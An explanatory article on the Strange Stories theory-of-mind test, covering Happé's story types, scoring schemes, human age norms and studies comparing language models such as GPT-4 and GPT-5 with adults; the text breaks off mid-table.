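# Double bluffs, white lies and misunderstandings: language models on the Strange Stories test

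## The Strange Stories test and how people score on it

The Strange Stories test is a set of short written stories that psychologists use to measure how well someone understands what others think, want and intend. In each story a character says or does something that is not literally true, or not what it seems, and the reader has to explain why. The psychologist Francesca Happé published the test in 1994 for research on autism. Psychologists have since given it to schoolchildren, older adults and patients with conditions such as epilepsy and schizophrenia. Since 2023 researchers have also given the stories to language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared their answers with those of people.

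### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others and to use them to explain what others do. Psychologists usually test it in young children with the false-belief task. *What Do You Have in Mind?* (Eddy, 2019) describes the best-known version, in which a puppet called Sally puts a ball in one place and leaves. While she is away, another puppet, Anne, moves the ball. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where she will look for it. The right answer is the old place, and a child who gives it has set aside what they know and reasoned from what Sally believes. Children can usually give this answer aloud from about the age of four.

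In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith reported that 80% of the autistic children they tested failed a task of this kind, while most four-year-olds and most children with intellectual disabilities passed. Many psychologists concluded that autism involves a specific difficulty with theory of mind. The 20% who passed were hard to reconcile with this conclusion, and later studies of autistic people with normal verbal intelligence found many more who passed. Some even passed second-order tasks, which require working out what one character thinks another character thinks. Yet these people still had marked difficulties in everyday social life.

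Happé (1994), in *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind*, set out two possible explanations for why some autistic people pass theory of mind tasks. They may have a theory of mind that developed late or that some other difficulty keeps them from using. Or they may have found a way to solve the tasks without one, which is easier when the story spells out who saw what. The tasks were also too easy to settle the matter. Baron-Cohen, Jolliffe and colleagues (1997), in *Another advanced test of theory of mind*, pointed out that second-order tests don't distinguish between people beyond a mental age of about six, so passing one is weak evidence of adult ability.

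### Happé's 24 stories

Happé wanted a test closer to ordinary life, where people can make the same untrue remark for different reasons. Someone who praises a hideous dress may be trying to spare the owner's feelings, trying to trick her into wearing it, or joking. In conversation, tone of voice and the relationship between the two people usually make the motive clear. Happé wrote her stories so that the context would leave one natural explanation for a reader without autism.

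The test has 24 stories, two of each of twelve types: lie, white lie, joke, pretence, misunderstanding, persuasion, appearance and reality, figure of speech, sarcasm, forgetting, double bluff and contrary emotions. A white lie is a false statement made to spare the hearer's feelings or otherwise benefit them. A double bluff means telling the truth to someone who expects a lie, so that they end up with a false belief. In a misunderstanding story, someone forms a false belief about another person's words or actions, although nobody meant to mislead them. Six additional control stories describe a mishap with a purely physical cause, such as a power cut that leaves a meal undercooked.

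Two questions follow each of the 24 stories. The first, "Was it true, what X said?", checks comprehension. If the answer was wrong, the tester read the story out again, but 63 of the 73 participants needed no second attempt on any story. The score comes from the second question, "Why did X say that?" Happé marked each explanation right or wrong and noted separately whether it cited a mental state or a physical fact. When a boy calls a huge dog an elephant, "he's joking" and "the dog is big" both count as correct. A high total on the 1994 test therefore does not by itself show that someone explained the stories in terms of mental states, although on average 22.5 of the adults' 23.7 correct answers did so. A second rater, who did not know which group an answer came from, agreed with 92 to 100% of the marks, depending on the story type.

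| Group in the 1994 study | Number | Mean age | Mean score out of 24 | Mean number of wrong mental-state explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults without autism | 10 | 20.5 | 23.7 | 0.0 |
| Children without autism | 26 | 8.6 | 21.0 | 1.9 |
| People with intellectual disabilities | 13 | 19.4 | 21.4 | 0.7 |
| Autistic people who passed first-order false-belief tasks | 18 | 20.6 | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| Of these, six who consistently failed second-order tasks | 6 | 16.7 | 12.8 | 6.0 |
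| Of these, six who consistently passed second-order tasks | 6 | 17.7 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| Autistic people who failed false-belief tasks | 6 | 17.6 | 7.5 | 11.0 |

The autistic groups rank in the same order on the stories as on the false-belief tasks, with almost no overlap in scores, which is decent evidence that the two kinds of test draw on the same ability. But the stories also revealed errors that the older tasks missed. All six of the most able autistic participants attributed the wrong mental state to a character at least once, while none of the ten adults did. White lies and double bluffs were among the harder types. Of the 18 autistic participants who had passed first-order tasks, nine made this kind of error on at least one white-lie story and eight on a double bluff. Of the 26 children, four made it on a white lie and two on a double bluff.

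These 18 people gave about as many mental-state explanations as the group with intellectual disabilities (15.9 against 16.5), but far more of theirs did not fit the story. In the group that failed the false-belief tasks, one participant explained 15 of the 24 stories by saying that the character was having a joke. Frequent use of words like "thinks" and "pretends" is therefore weak evidence of understanding, because the explanation also has to fit the context.

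The groups were small, and the comparison with adults is rough because the ten adults were mostly students, probably more intelligent than even the most able autistic group, and took the stories home overnight. But the main result has held up with better-matched groups. *The Strange Stories Test* (Jolliffe and Baron-Cohen, 1999) compared adults with autism or Asperger syndrome with other adults of the same age and IQ. The autistic adults again did worse on the stories but normally on a control task, and again tended to explain the remark in isolation.

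### The 2009 revision and its control stories

Nobody scored below five out of six on Happé's control stories. A person who did badly on the 24 main stories might therefore have had trouble with any text that requires readers to connect information across several sentences, and the controls would have been too easy to reveal it. White, Hill and colleagues (2009), a group that included Happé and Frith, set out to fix this problem in *Revisiting the Strange Stories*.

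They used eight mental-state stories, each with a question that a reader can answer fully only by citing what a character thinks, wants or intends. Brain-imaging researchers had picked these eight in 1995 as the most demanding of the original set. The stories, all printed in the appendix, are two double bluffs, two persuasion stories, two white lies and two misunderstandings. Each story now has one open question and no longer includes the question about truth. There are also four control sets of eight passages each. Each successive set leaves out one more thing that a mental-state story requires.

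| Control set | Example | What a good score on it rules out as the cause of a poor score on the mental-state stories |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Why only one of two boys may go on a rollercoaster with a height limit | Difficulty in thinking about people at all |
| Animal | Why penguins in a huddle keep changing places | Difficulty in thinking about living agents |
| Nature | Why an empty fountain starts to spout after the sky darkens | Difficulty in drawing inferences across several sentences |
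| Unlinked sentences | Recalling one fact from a string of unrelated sentences | Difficulty in understanding and remembering a sentence |

A pilot study had used older human stories that were too hard for children, since some required knowledge of things like interest rates. For the main experiment, White and colleagues replaced the hardest four and matched the sets for difficulty. The 27 children without autism averaged 11 or 12 points out of 16 on every set of stories, and 9 on the unlinked sentences.

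The 45 autistic children, aged 7 to 12 and mostly in mainstream schools, scored below the children without autism on the mental-state, human and animal sets. White and colleagues found no significant difference on the nature stories or the unlinked sentences, so general trouble with reading is a poor explanation of the low scores. These were concentrated in the 15 autistic children who had done very badly on a separate battery of twelve theory-of-mind tasks. The other 30 did not differ significantly from the children without autism on any set.

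The difficulty with the human and animal stories is less obvious, since neither set requires reasoning about thoughts. White and colleagues suggest that most readers may think about minds whenever a person or an animal appears in a story, even when they don't need to, and do better as a result. They also suggest that understanding living agents may be part of theory of mind. Either way, the human stories are an imperfect control, and White and colleagues recommend the nature stories as the cleanest comparison. A small caution is that the children took the animal and nature sets about four months after the others.

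### Scoring from 0 to 2

White and colleagues also replaced right-or-wrong marking with three grades, which most later studies have adopted in some form. An answer earns 2 points if it is fully correct, 1 if it is partly or only implicitly correct, and 0 if it is wrong or irrelevant. On a mental-state story, an answer generally has to give the thought or intention behind the behaviour to earn full credit. An answer that gives only a true fact, a practical outcome or a character trait usually earns partial credit. The control stories use the same three grades, but the answer has to give a physical cause instead of a thought. The maximum score for eight stories is 16.

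Grading the answers requires judgement. Agreement between two raters was 0.89 in the pilot and 0.81 in the main experiment, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some scorers record mental-state language separately from the points. In TEDS's *ToM Stories*, a scoring sheet from the British Twins Early Development Study, the scorer also notes how many mental states are nested in an answer, so that "he thinks she wants" counts as two.

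### What children and adults score

The most complete figures for children come from a version with twelve stories, one of each type, and a maximum of 24 points. In *A clinical assessment tool for advanced theory of mind performance*, O'Hare, Bremner and colleagues (2009) gave it to 140 typically developing children and found no significant difference between boys and girls. O'Hare and colleagues' *Erratum* (2010) gives the corrected averages.

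| Age | Total (of 24) | White lie (of 2) | Misunderstanding (of 2) | Double bluff (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.67 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 6.35 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 10.88 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 11.65 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 15.06 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 15.57 | 1.71 | 1.57 | 1.14 |
| 11 | 14.68 | 1.73 | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 19.00 | 1.86 | 1.43 | 0.86 |

The dip at age eleven may well be noise, since there were fewer than 18 children per year of age on average. The gap between the story types is harder to dismiss as noise. By nine, children get close to full marks on the white lie, while twelve-year-olds still average less than half marks on the double bluff. But each column covers only one story, so part of the gap may be due to the particular stories rather than their types.

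Adults do much better, but they do not score perfectly when answers are marked in three grades. In the pilot study of White and colleagues, 85% of the 40 adults without autism scored 12 or more out of 16 on the mental-state stories, as did 74% of the 23 autistic adults. The two groups no longer differed clearly in accuracy on these stories, but the autistic adults took longer over them. They were not significantly slower on the physical stories.

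Age also affects scores later in life. Hao and Liu (2016), in *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, gave five stories to 204 people in Beijing aged 8 to 70 and found that scores followed a curve across the age groups. Earlier research had found that scores rose into adolescence and declined from early to late adulthood. "Human level" on this test is therefore imprecise unless it specifies which people and which stories are meant.

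The number of stories also varies a good deal. Several recent studies of children use only five. A 13-story adaptation, the Advanced Theory of Mind Task, is used in Italy, where researchers later gave it to GPT models. *Qualitative Differences in Attribution of Mental States to Other People in Autism* (Mazza, Pino and colleagues, 2021) describes its standard scoring, which gives one point for each story if both the truth question and the why question are answered correctly, for a maximum of 13. The Italian test contains two white lies, two misunderstandings and one double bluff. In the 2021 study, 60 of 63 psychology students answered the double bluff's truth question correctly, compared with 37 of 44 autistic participants and 38 of 59 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder.

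### One ability or several

Adding up the points from a dozen stories makes sense only if the stories measure much the same thing. There is fairly good evidence that they do for children. Devine and Hughes (2013), in *Silent Films and Strange Stories*, tested 230 children aged 8 to 13 with a selection of the stories and with short silent film clips that raise similar questions. A single factor accounted for the pattern of answers to both, and scores on it rose with age even after controlling for verbal ability and family affluence. Devine and Hughes (2016), in *Measuring theory of mind across middle childhood*, extended the work to 460 children, whose results were stable when they took the tasks again.

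The evidence for adults is weaker. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* reports that different theory-of-mind tests hardly correlate with one another. The strongest correlation was between the Strange Stories and higher-order false-belief tasks, and it remained after the researchers controlled for language, social background and executive function (the mental control needed to plan and switch attention). They suggest that both tests measure the ability to hold or switch between different perspectives, which is narrower than theory of mind as a whole. Nawaz, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *What does the Strange Stories test measure?*, also note that recent analyses have cast doubt on the links between the stories and related tests.

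Differences in scores might instead reflect language ability, because the test consists of reading and explaining. In the pilot study by White and colleagues, children with better vocabularies did better on the stories. But Happé's participants with intellectual disabilities had an average verbal IQ of 57 and still scored 21.4 out of 24. Verbal skill evidently helps, but people can do well on the original stories without much of it.

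### Putting a story to a language model

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It continues a given passage one word fragment at a time. To test a model, a researcher sends it the story and its question, which together are called the prompt, and saves the reply. Human raters can then score the reply with the same guide they would use for a child's.

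*Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) clearly describes the procedure for three related tests built on social stories. A script read the questions from a spreadsheet, sent them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and stored the answers. Two raters scored all the answers using the original manuals. In early trials the models rambled and offered several possible explanations at once, so the researchers added instructions to the prompt to prevent this. These instructions were a kind of help, but a different kind from the one Happé's participants received, which was a picture with each story and a tester ready to read the story aloud again.

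A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Holl-Etten and colleagues ran each test ten times per condition. In many studies, researchers open a separate conversation, or session, for each run and count it as one participant. But ten sessions with one model all sample the same system, whereas ten people differ in age, schooling and experience.

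## What a reader must work out in each kind of story

Six of the eight mental-state stories in the 2009 revision are double bluffs, white lies and misunderstandings, two of each. The reasoning needed for a good answer varies a lot, sometimes even between two stories of the same type.

### The captured soldier

In one of the double bluff stories, the Red army has captured a soldier from the Blue army and wants to know where his side keeps its tanks. The captors know that the tanks are either by the sea or in the mountains, and they expect the prisoner to lie to save his army. The prisoner is brave and clever and will not let them find the tanks, which are in the mountains. When they ask him, he says the tanks are in the mountains. The reader must explain why he said that.

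A full explanation has five steps:

1. The prisoner wants to keep the tanks safe.
2. The captors believe that he wants this.
3. They therefore expect him to lie.
4. The prisoner realises that they expect a lie.
5. He tells the truth so that they will believe the tanks are by the sea.

The first three steps are in the text, but the reader has to supply the other two. Happé writes only that the prisoner is clever and never mentions that he knows what his captors expect.

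"He realises that they expect a lie" is a second-order thought, with two nested mental states. Spelling out what a lie is raises the number to four, because the prisoner realises that the captors think he wants them to believe something false. The number of mental states that scorers count in an answer therefore depends partly on whether the person used the word "lie".

Real answers from children on TEDS's scoring sheet show how the reasoning can stop partway. One eleven-year-old explained that the prisoner wanted to lie and "accidentally told the truth". This child understood that the prisoner would normally want to lie, but missed that the truth could serve the same purpose. A nine-year-old saw that the prisoner was tricking his captors but assumed they would believe him and go to the mountains. To make the trick work, the child had to add that someone would then move the tanks or hide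 them underground.

Whether the prisoner should tell the truth depends on how likely the captors are to disbelieve him. Suppose that they can search only one place, and that with probability q they assume he is lying, whatever he says, and search the other place. A true answer saves the tanks if the captors disbelieve it, which has probability q, and a lie saves them if the captors believe it, which has probability 1 − q. The truth is therefore better when q is greater than one half. At q = 0.7, for example, the truth saves the tanks 70% of the time and a lie saves them 30% of the time. If he said nothing, the captors would have to guess and the tanks would survive half the time, so whenever the truth is better than a lie, it is also better than silence.

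In the story, the captors think that the prisoner "will certainly lie", so q, the probability that they disbelieve him, is 1. Telling the truth is then sure to save the tanks, and lying is sure to lose them. This also depends on there being only two hiding places. If there were three, captors who saw through a lie would still have to choose between two places and might pick the wrong one. If they chose at random, telling the truth would be better only if q were above two thirds.

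The plan fails if the captors expect him to tell the truth as a trick, because they will then search the mountains. In that case he should say that the tanks are by the sea. If they expect that too, he should go back to the truth, and so on without end. The philosopher James Edwin Mahon, in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, distinguishes the first few levels by whether the listener distrusts the speaker and how openly. In an ordinary bluff, the speaker thinks that the listener trusts him and says something false. In a double bluff, he thinks that the listener secretly distrusts him and says something true. In a triple bluff, the listener openly distrusts him and expects a double bluff, so he says something false.

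Game theorists call this situation matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A player loses if the opponent predicts their choice, so the only stable solution is for both sides to choose at random with equal chances. The tanks would then survive half the time, whatever the prisoner said. A reader can therefore go wrong by reasoning too far as well as by not reasoning far enough. The reader has a fairly good reason to stop at the double bluff, since in the story the captors are certain that the prisoner will lie and only the prisoner is clever.

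### The brothers and the paddle

In the other double-bluff story, Jim knows that his brother Simon never tells the truth. Simon has stolen Jim's ping-pong paddle and hidden it. Jim has looked everywhere except in the cupboard and under Simon's bed, so he asks Simon which of the two it is. Simon says the paddle is under his bed. The reader must explain why Jim will look in the cupboard.

This question is about the listener, who has to do more than distrust what he hears. Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, give two sample answers. In one, Jim can't trust Simon and so needs to check both places. In the better one, Jim concludes that the opposite of Simon's statement must be true and goes to the cupboard. When there are just two possibilities, someone who always lies is as useful a source as someone who is always honest. If Jim starts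 out with no idea where the paddle is, and Simon lies with probability p, then on hearing "under the bed" Jim should think that the paddle is in the cupboard with probability p. Simon's answer would be useless if p were one half, but he always lies, so p is 1 and Jim can be sure the paddle is in the cupboard.

Simon tells an ordinary lie and Jim sees through it, so by the usual definition this is not a double bluff. It would be one if Simon knew his own reputation and truthfully said "under the bed" to send Jim to the cupboard, but he can't do that because he never tells the truth. The story is also simpler than the captured soldier's, because the reader doesn't have to consider what Simon thinks Jim expects. Seeing that Jim knows Simon lies is enough for full credit under the scoring guide.

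Both stories do have a listener who takes a statement to mean its opposite. The prisoner takes advantage of this habit in his captors, while Jim acts on it himself. Researchers have often overlooked the difference. *Investigating the Genetic Basis of Theory of Mind (ToM)*, a study of gene variants, uses two stories for its double-bluff task: a prisoner story and a version of the brothers story with a fan in place of the paddle. It describes both as stories in which a known liar deliberately gives the wrong direction. That description fits the brothers story but not the published prisoner story, in which the prisoner gives the right direction.

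A combined score for the two stories is therefore hard to interpret. Someone who understands the paddle story but not the prisoner story can still get half the points for "double bluff". Nawaz and colleagues, who tested 210 Pakistani and 46 British children, sensibly examined differences within each type of story as well as between types.

### The ugly hat and the encyclopedias

In the first white-lie story, Peter's Aunt Jane visits in a new hat. Peter loves his aunt but thinks the hat is very ugly and makes her look silly. When she asks how he likes it, he says it is very nice. In the second, Helen has waited all year for Christmas because she wants a rabbit. On Christmas Day, with the whole family standing round, she opens a big box from her parents and finds a set of encyclopedias, which she doesn't want at all. When her parents ask whether she likes it, she says it is lovely and just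 what she wanted.

In both stories the statement is about the speaker's own taste. Only Peter knows for certain what he thinks of the hat, and his aunt can't check by looking somewhere else, as the captors could. He wants her to believe, for her own sake, that he likes it. The reader therefore has to work out that the lie is meant to benefit the hearer. An answer such as "so that she won't shout at him" explains why Peter might lie, but it makes the lie selfish.

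Peter wants his aunt to think that he likes the hat, which is as complicated as many of the thoughts in the tank story. But a reader can give a good answer without working this out. "He didn't want to hurt her feelings" is enough, and many children have probably heard an adult say it. This plausibly explains why the children tested by O'Hare and colleagues did so much better on the white lie than on the double bluff.

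The two kinds of story may also draw on different abilities. Hao and Liu classify the double bluff as a test of understanding beliefs and intentions, and the white lie as a test of understanding feelings. Their four age groups differed significantly on the double bluff but not on the white lie. However, when they tested for a curved relationship with age, scores on both stories rose and then fell in a similar way, which weakens the contrast.

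Helen's motive is harder to work out than Peter's. The reader learns that Peter loves his aunt, but not how Helen feels about her parents, so the reader must infer her motive from knowing how people receive presents. It is also less clear what she expects her parents to believe. She knew that she could ask for a rabbit, but Happé leaves open whether she did. If she had asked, her parents would have good reason to doubt that encyclopedias were just what she wanted.

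The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) distinguishes white lies, which the speaker wants the hearer to believe, from polite untruths, which the speaker does not. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" may expect the visitor to understand that she doesn't want to see him, in which case the servant isn't trying to deceive anyone. The hat story is more clearly a white lie. It closely resembles an example that linguists presented to people in Ecuador, in which a man tells his wife that her new dress looks good on her although he finds it ugly and too tight. Helen might be telling a white lie or just saying what people usually say when they open a present. The scoring guide allows full credit for either the wish to spare her parents' feelings or the wish to avoid being rude, so an answer doesn't have to settle which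 she is doing.

### Mrs Peabody and the burglar

In the first misunderstanding story, old Mrs Peabody is walking home late at night, afraid as always that someone will attack and rob her. A man steps out of the shadows and walks towards her to ask the time. She trembles, offers him her purse and begs him not to hurt her. In the second story, a burglar is running home after robbing a shop when a policeman sees him drop a glove. The policeman doesn't know the man is a burglar and only wants to tell him he dropped it. When the policeman shouts at him to stop, the burglar puts his hands up and admits to the break-in.

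Both characters draw a false conclusion from real evidence. A stranger coming out of the dark might well be a robber, and a policeman who shouts "stop" at a man running from a burglary usually knows about the crime. Mrs Peabody is wrong about what the man intends, while the burglar is wrong about what the policeman knows. A correct explanation of either mistake contains two mental states, as in "she thinks that he wants to rob her" or "he thinks that the policeman knows".

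These stories resemble the Sally and Anne task in that the reader knows the truth and a character does not. In that task, the child knows what Sally has seen and must predict what she will do. Here the reader knows what the character did and must infer the belief behind it. That belief is also about another person's mind, whereas Sally's is about the location of a ball. A reader who attends only to the facts therefore cannot explain why the character hands the man a purse when he wanted to know the time.

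| Type | Story | Is the statement true? | Does anyone intend to deceive? | Who ends up with a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double bluff | Captured soldier | Yes | Yes, the prisoner | The captors, if the plan works |
| Double bluff, in name only | Brothers and paddle | No | Yes, Simon | Nobody, because Jim sees through the lie |
| White lie | Ugly hat | No | Yes, Peter | Aunt Jane, if she believes him |
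| White lie | Encyclopedias | No | Probably, Helen | Her parents, if they believe her |
| Misunderstanding | Mrs Peabody | Neither, because it is a plea | No | Mrs Peabody, about what the man wants |
| Misunderstanding | Burglar | Yes, he really did it | No | The burglar, about what the policeman knows |

Happé's original question about whether the remark was true suits some of these stories better than others. All 44 autistic participants tested by Mazza and colleagues answered it correctly for both white lies, but only 31 did so for one misunderstanding story and 41 for the other. The psychology students made few errors on any of the four stories. The question may cause part of the difficulty, because it makes little sense to ask whether a plea or a shout is true.

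### Deceiving without lying

The captured soldier tries to deceive his captors without lying to them. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person lies when they tell someone else something they believe is false and intend the other person to believe it. The soldier believes what he says and wants his captors to think it is false, so he isn't lying. But he does intend to give them a false belief about the tanks, and if he succeeds, he has deceived them.

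Jean-Paul Sartre's short story *The Wall* describes almost the reverse. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, thinks his comrade is hiding with his cousins. To mislead his interrogators, he tells them the man is in the cemetery. By chance the comrade has moved there, and they catch him. Ibbieta's statement was true and deceived nobody about where the man was, but he still lied on the traditional definition, which depends on what the speaker believes and intends rather than on whether the statement is true.

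An old joke, said to have been Sigmund Freud's favourite, also describes a double bluff. Two men meet on a train from Moscow, and one says that he is going to Pinsk. The other calls him a liar who says Pinsk only to make people think he is going to Minsk, when he is in fact going to Pinsk. The accusation is absurd because the accuser admits that the statement is true. A double bluff is also useless against him, since he has seen through it.

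Some philosophers define lying more broadly. Sissela Bok, for example, defined a lie as any intentionally deceptive message that someone states, so the prisoner is lying by her definition. According to *Lying and Deception*, several philosophers have recently argued that a lie need not involve an intention to deceive. That view could make Helen a liar even if she doesn't expect her parents to believe her, but it wouldn't make the prisoner one, because he says what he believes.

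Most people would say that a lie is still a lie when nobody believes it, and this fits the traditional definition. But Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed that to lie, a speaker must think that the circumstances justify the listener in taking him to be truthful. As Mahon points out, it follows that a speaker can't lie to someone he knows has no reason to trust him. If Simon knew what Jim thought of him, he would not be lying to Jim about the paddle. This result is strange enough to be a decent reason to prefer the traditional definition here.

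A reader can't rely on a simple rule such as "find the false statement and explain the motive for it" throughout the test. The rule works for the hat and the encyclopedias, but the prisoner in the tank story says nothing false. A reader who assumes that deception requires a false statement will conclude either that he lied about the location or that he gave in. To answer correctly, the reader must distinguish what the prisoner says from what he wants his captors to believe.

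### Cue phrases

Each story contains phrases that point towards the intended explanation, and some of them come close to giving the answer away.

| Story | Wording that helps | What the reader still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Captured soldier | The captors think "he will certainly lie to them"; the prisoner is "very clever" | He foresees their disbelief and makes use of it |
| Brothers and paddle | Simon "never tells the truth" and Jim knows this; the question itself mentions the cupboard | Jim believes the opposite of what Simon says |
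| Ugly hat | Peter "loves his aunt very much" | He wants to spare her feelings |
| Encyclopedias | Helen "did not want" them "at all" | She wants to spare her parents' feelings |
| Mrs Peabody | She is "always afraid that someone will attack her and rob her" | She thinks that this man is about to do so |
| Burglar | The policeman "doesn't know the man is a burglar" | The burglar thinks that he does know |

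The paddle story and Mrs Peabody's give the reader the most help. A reader can answer the question about Mrs Peabody by applying her general fear, stated in the second sentence, to the man who appears a few lines later. The encyclopedias story gives the least help, since it contains nothing about Helen's motive. The captured soldier's story falls in between. It states the captors' expectation almost word for word, but the reader has to work out that the prisoner knows about it and how he uses that knowledge.

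These phrases make it hard to tell how someone reached an answer, because a person or a program could produce some of the right answers by joining phrases already on the page, without following anyone's reasoning. But researchers can't simply delete them. If the captors were not sure that the prisoner would lie, q could take any value, and "he was frightened and told the truth" would become a reasonable answer. Researchers have since written shortened and padded versions of the tank story, which have the same problem.

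*Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with people on an adapted version of the test. The number of relevant cues in a story strongly affected the performance of the earlier and smaller models, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, did about as well as people even in the hardest conditions. Some models may therefore rely on cues, but that is a poor general explanation of why models get these stories right.

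A reader can also take a shortcut by recognising the type of story. Under the scoring guide of White and colleagues, an answer that identifies the prisoner's statement as a double bluff, or Peter's as a white lie, can earn full credit. Someone who has met many such stories may know the right term at once without working through the steps. Adults do this too, and it is hardly a failure of understanding, but it makes a correct label weaker evidence of reasoning than an explanation of who expects what.

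## Models and adults compared on the published stories

Most comparisons of language models with adults use published stories, which the models may have seen in training. The earliest studies were small. In later ones, GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored higher than the average adult participant. Whether this puts them "above human level", as several authors have written, depends a good deal on who the adults were and how they took the test.

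### ChatGPT and GPT-3

*Do conversational agents have a theory of mind?* (2023) is a case study of ChatGPT, posted less than three months after the chatbot's release. ChatGPT explained the Strange Stories correctly but did much worse on the hinting task, in which a character drops a hint and the reader has to say what the character wants. Its answers improved when the researchers asked directly about the character's intentions. The Strange Stories may have been easier because their question, "Why did X say that?", already asks for a motive.

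*Can a conversational agent pass theory-of-mind tasks?* (Brunet-Gouet, Vidal and Roux, 2023), the expanded version from June, added an experiment with GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than the earlier model on the hinting task but still scored below the average for healthy people. Brunet-Gouet and colleagues could not rule out that ChatGPT had already seen the Strange Stories in training, so its success on them was weak evidence of anything beyond recall.

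Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, gave Happé's 24 stories to GPT-3 and 44 undergraduates, with the same instructions and examples. They chose a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had not trained on human ratings of its answers, because they wanted to know how far exposure to language alone could account for theory of mind. Two assistants marked the explanations without knowing that a program had written some of them, and a third settled disagreements.

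GPT-3 got 83% of the explanations right and the students 86%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.73). The model did better than 36% of the students. In a separate comparison of four basic versions of GPT-3, accuracy rose with model size, from 18% for the smallest to 75% for the largest.

The non-significant difference does not show that the model and the students performed equally well. With only 24 stories, each worth about four percentage points, a modest gap would have gone undetected. Jones and colleagues also removed 16 of the 44 students for poor scores on the control stories, along with every trial in which a student got the truth question wrong. They acknowledge that such exclusions can inflate the human average. The model also had help, because its prompt for the "why" question included the correct answer to the truth question. It had the whole story available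 while answering, whereas the students could not look back at it.

Even the students who remained got only 80% on the control stories, which have nothing to do with anyone's thoughts, so some of their errors on the main stories were probably lapses of attention or reading. GPT-3 also did best on the Strange Stories out of the six tests that Jones and colleagues used. On a false-belief task it scored 74%, compared with 83% for people, and on a test of indirect requests it treated every remark as a request.

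### Fifteen sessions and fifty adults

Most later authors cite *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, by James Strachan and colleagues. The researchers used the eight mental-state stories from the 2009 revision and marked each answer from 0 to 2. They ran 15 separate sessions each with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, which Meta had made available for anyone to download. They tested the two GPT models on the ChatGPT website in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 was released, and tested LLaMA2 that autumn.

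The human participants were 50 adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were native English speakers aged 18 to 70 with no history of psychiatric conditions or dyslexia. Each person and each model session went through the eight published stories and then four new ones. No model's scores differed significantly between the published and new stories.

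| Model | Difference from the adults, in points out of 16 | Effect size r (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 2 higher | 0.60 (0.46 to 0.72) | 0.00001 |
| GPT-3.5 | about 1 lower | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.44) | 0.11 |
| LLaMA2-70B | about 2 lower | 0.41 (0.24 to 0.60) | 0.005 |

The differences in points are converted from 0.13, −0.06 and −0.13, which Strachan and colleagues label Z. These values are much too small to be test statistics with the reported p-values, but they make sense as differences in the proportion of points earned. A difference of 0.13 on a 16-point scale is about two points.

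GPT-4 clearly outscored the adults, and LLaMA2-70B clearly fell below them. The result for GPT-3.5 is inconclusive, because a further analysis found the data only about twice as likely if GPT-3.5 and the adults were equal as if they differed. Smaller versions of LLaMA2 did far worse, scoring about four and five points below the largest version. They also repeated the question or otherwise failed to answer so often that Strachan and colleagues doubted the quality of the data.

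People and models did not consistently fail the same stories, so the low scores did not come from a few stories that everyone found hard. Scores for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B varied more from story to story than GPT-4's did.

### Did the models improve as they went along?

All the stories in a session appeared in one chat, so a model could draw on earlier stories and might pick up the pattern of the test. GPT-3.5 at first appeared to do this, because its scores rose steeply during a session. Strachan and colleagues estimated that its odds of earning credit roughly doubled with each successive story. GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B showed no significant trend.

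GPT-3.5 did better on later stories, but every session had used the same order, so those stories might have been easier for it. When Strachan and colleagues ran 12 more sessions with the stories in random order, the trend disappeared, which meant GPT-3.5 had not been learning the Strange Stories as it went. On the study's irony test, however, GPT-3.5 still did better on later items when the order was random.

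A reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour asked why the researchers had not opened a new chat for every story. According to the journal's *Peer Review Information*, the researchers replied that psychologists had validated the tests as complete sets and that they wanted to preserve each test's coverage. Using one chat for all the stories keeps the procedure close to the one people follow, but it also means that the eight answers in a session are not fully independent, even where no trend appears.

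### Full-credit answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same research group, reports how often answers were fully correct, which an average score doesn't show. The researchers kept only answers that had earned 2 points because they needed fully correct ones for an experiment on whether people can tell human writing from a model's.

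In the 2024 data, GPT-4 earned full credit on 119 of 120 answers, and adults earned it on 295 of 400. GPT-4 averaged 7.9 full-credit answers out of eight per session, and the adults averaged 5.9 each. About two of the average adult's eight answers were therefore scored as incomplete or wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the same eight stories and collected new human answers. All 120 of the model's answers earned full credit, as did 267 human answers. They report 424 human answers from 53 people and say they excluded nine people who had taken the test before. It is unclear whether the 53 includes those nine, so the proportion of human answers that earned full credit is uncertain. Either way, people again scored well below the model.

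### ChatGPT beside autistic and non-autistic adults

*Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* (Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT with 54 Italians without autism and 51 autistic Italians, who took the 13-story Italian version individually on paper. The autistic group had an average IQ of about 100, and both groups had an average age in the early twenties. In early 2024 the researchers ran the test in Italian once each with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and treated each model as a single case.

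| Participant | Strange Stories (of 13) | Naming emotions (of 58) |
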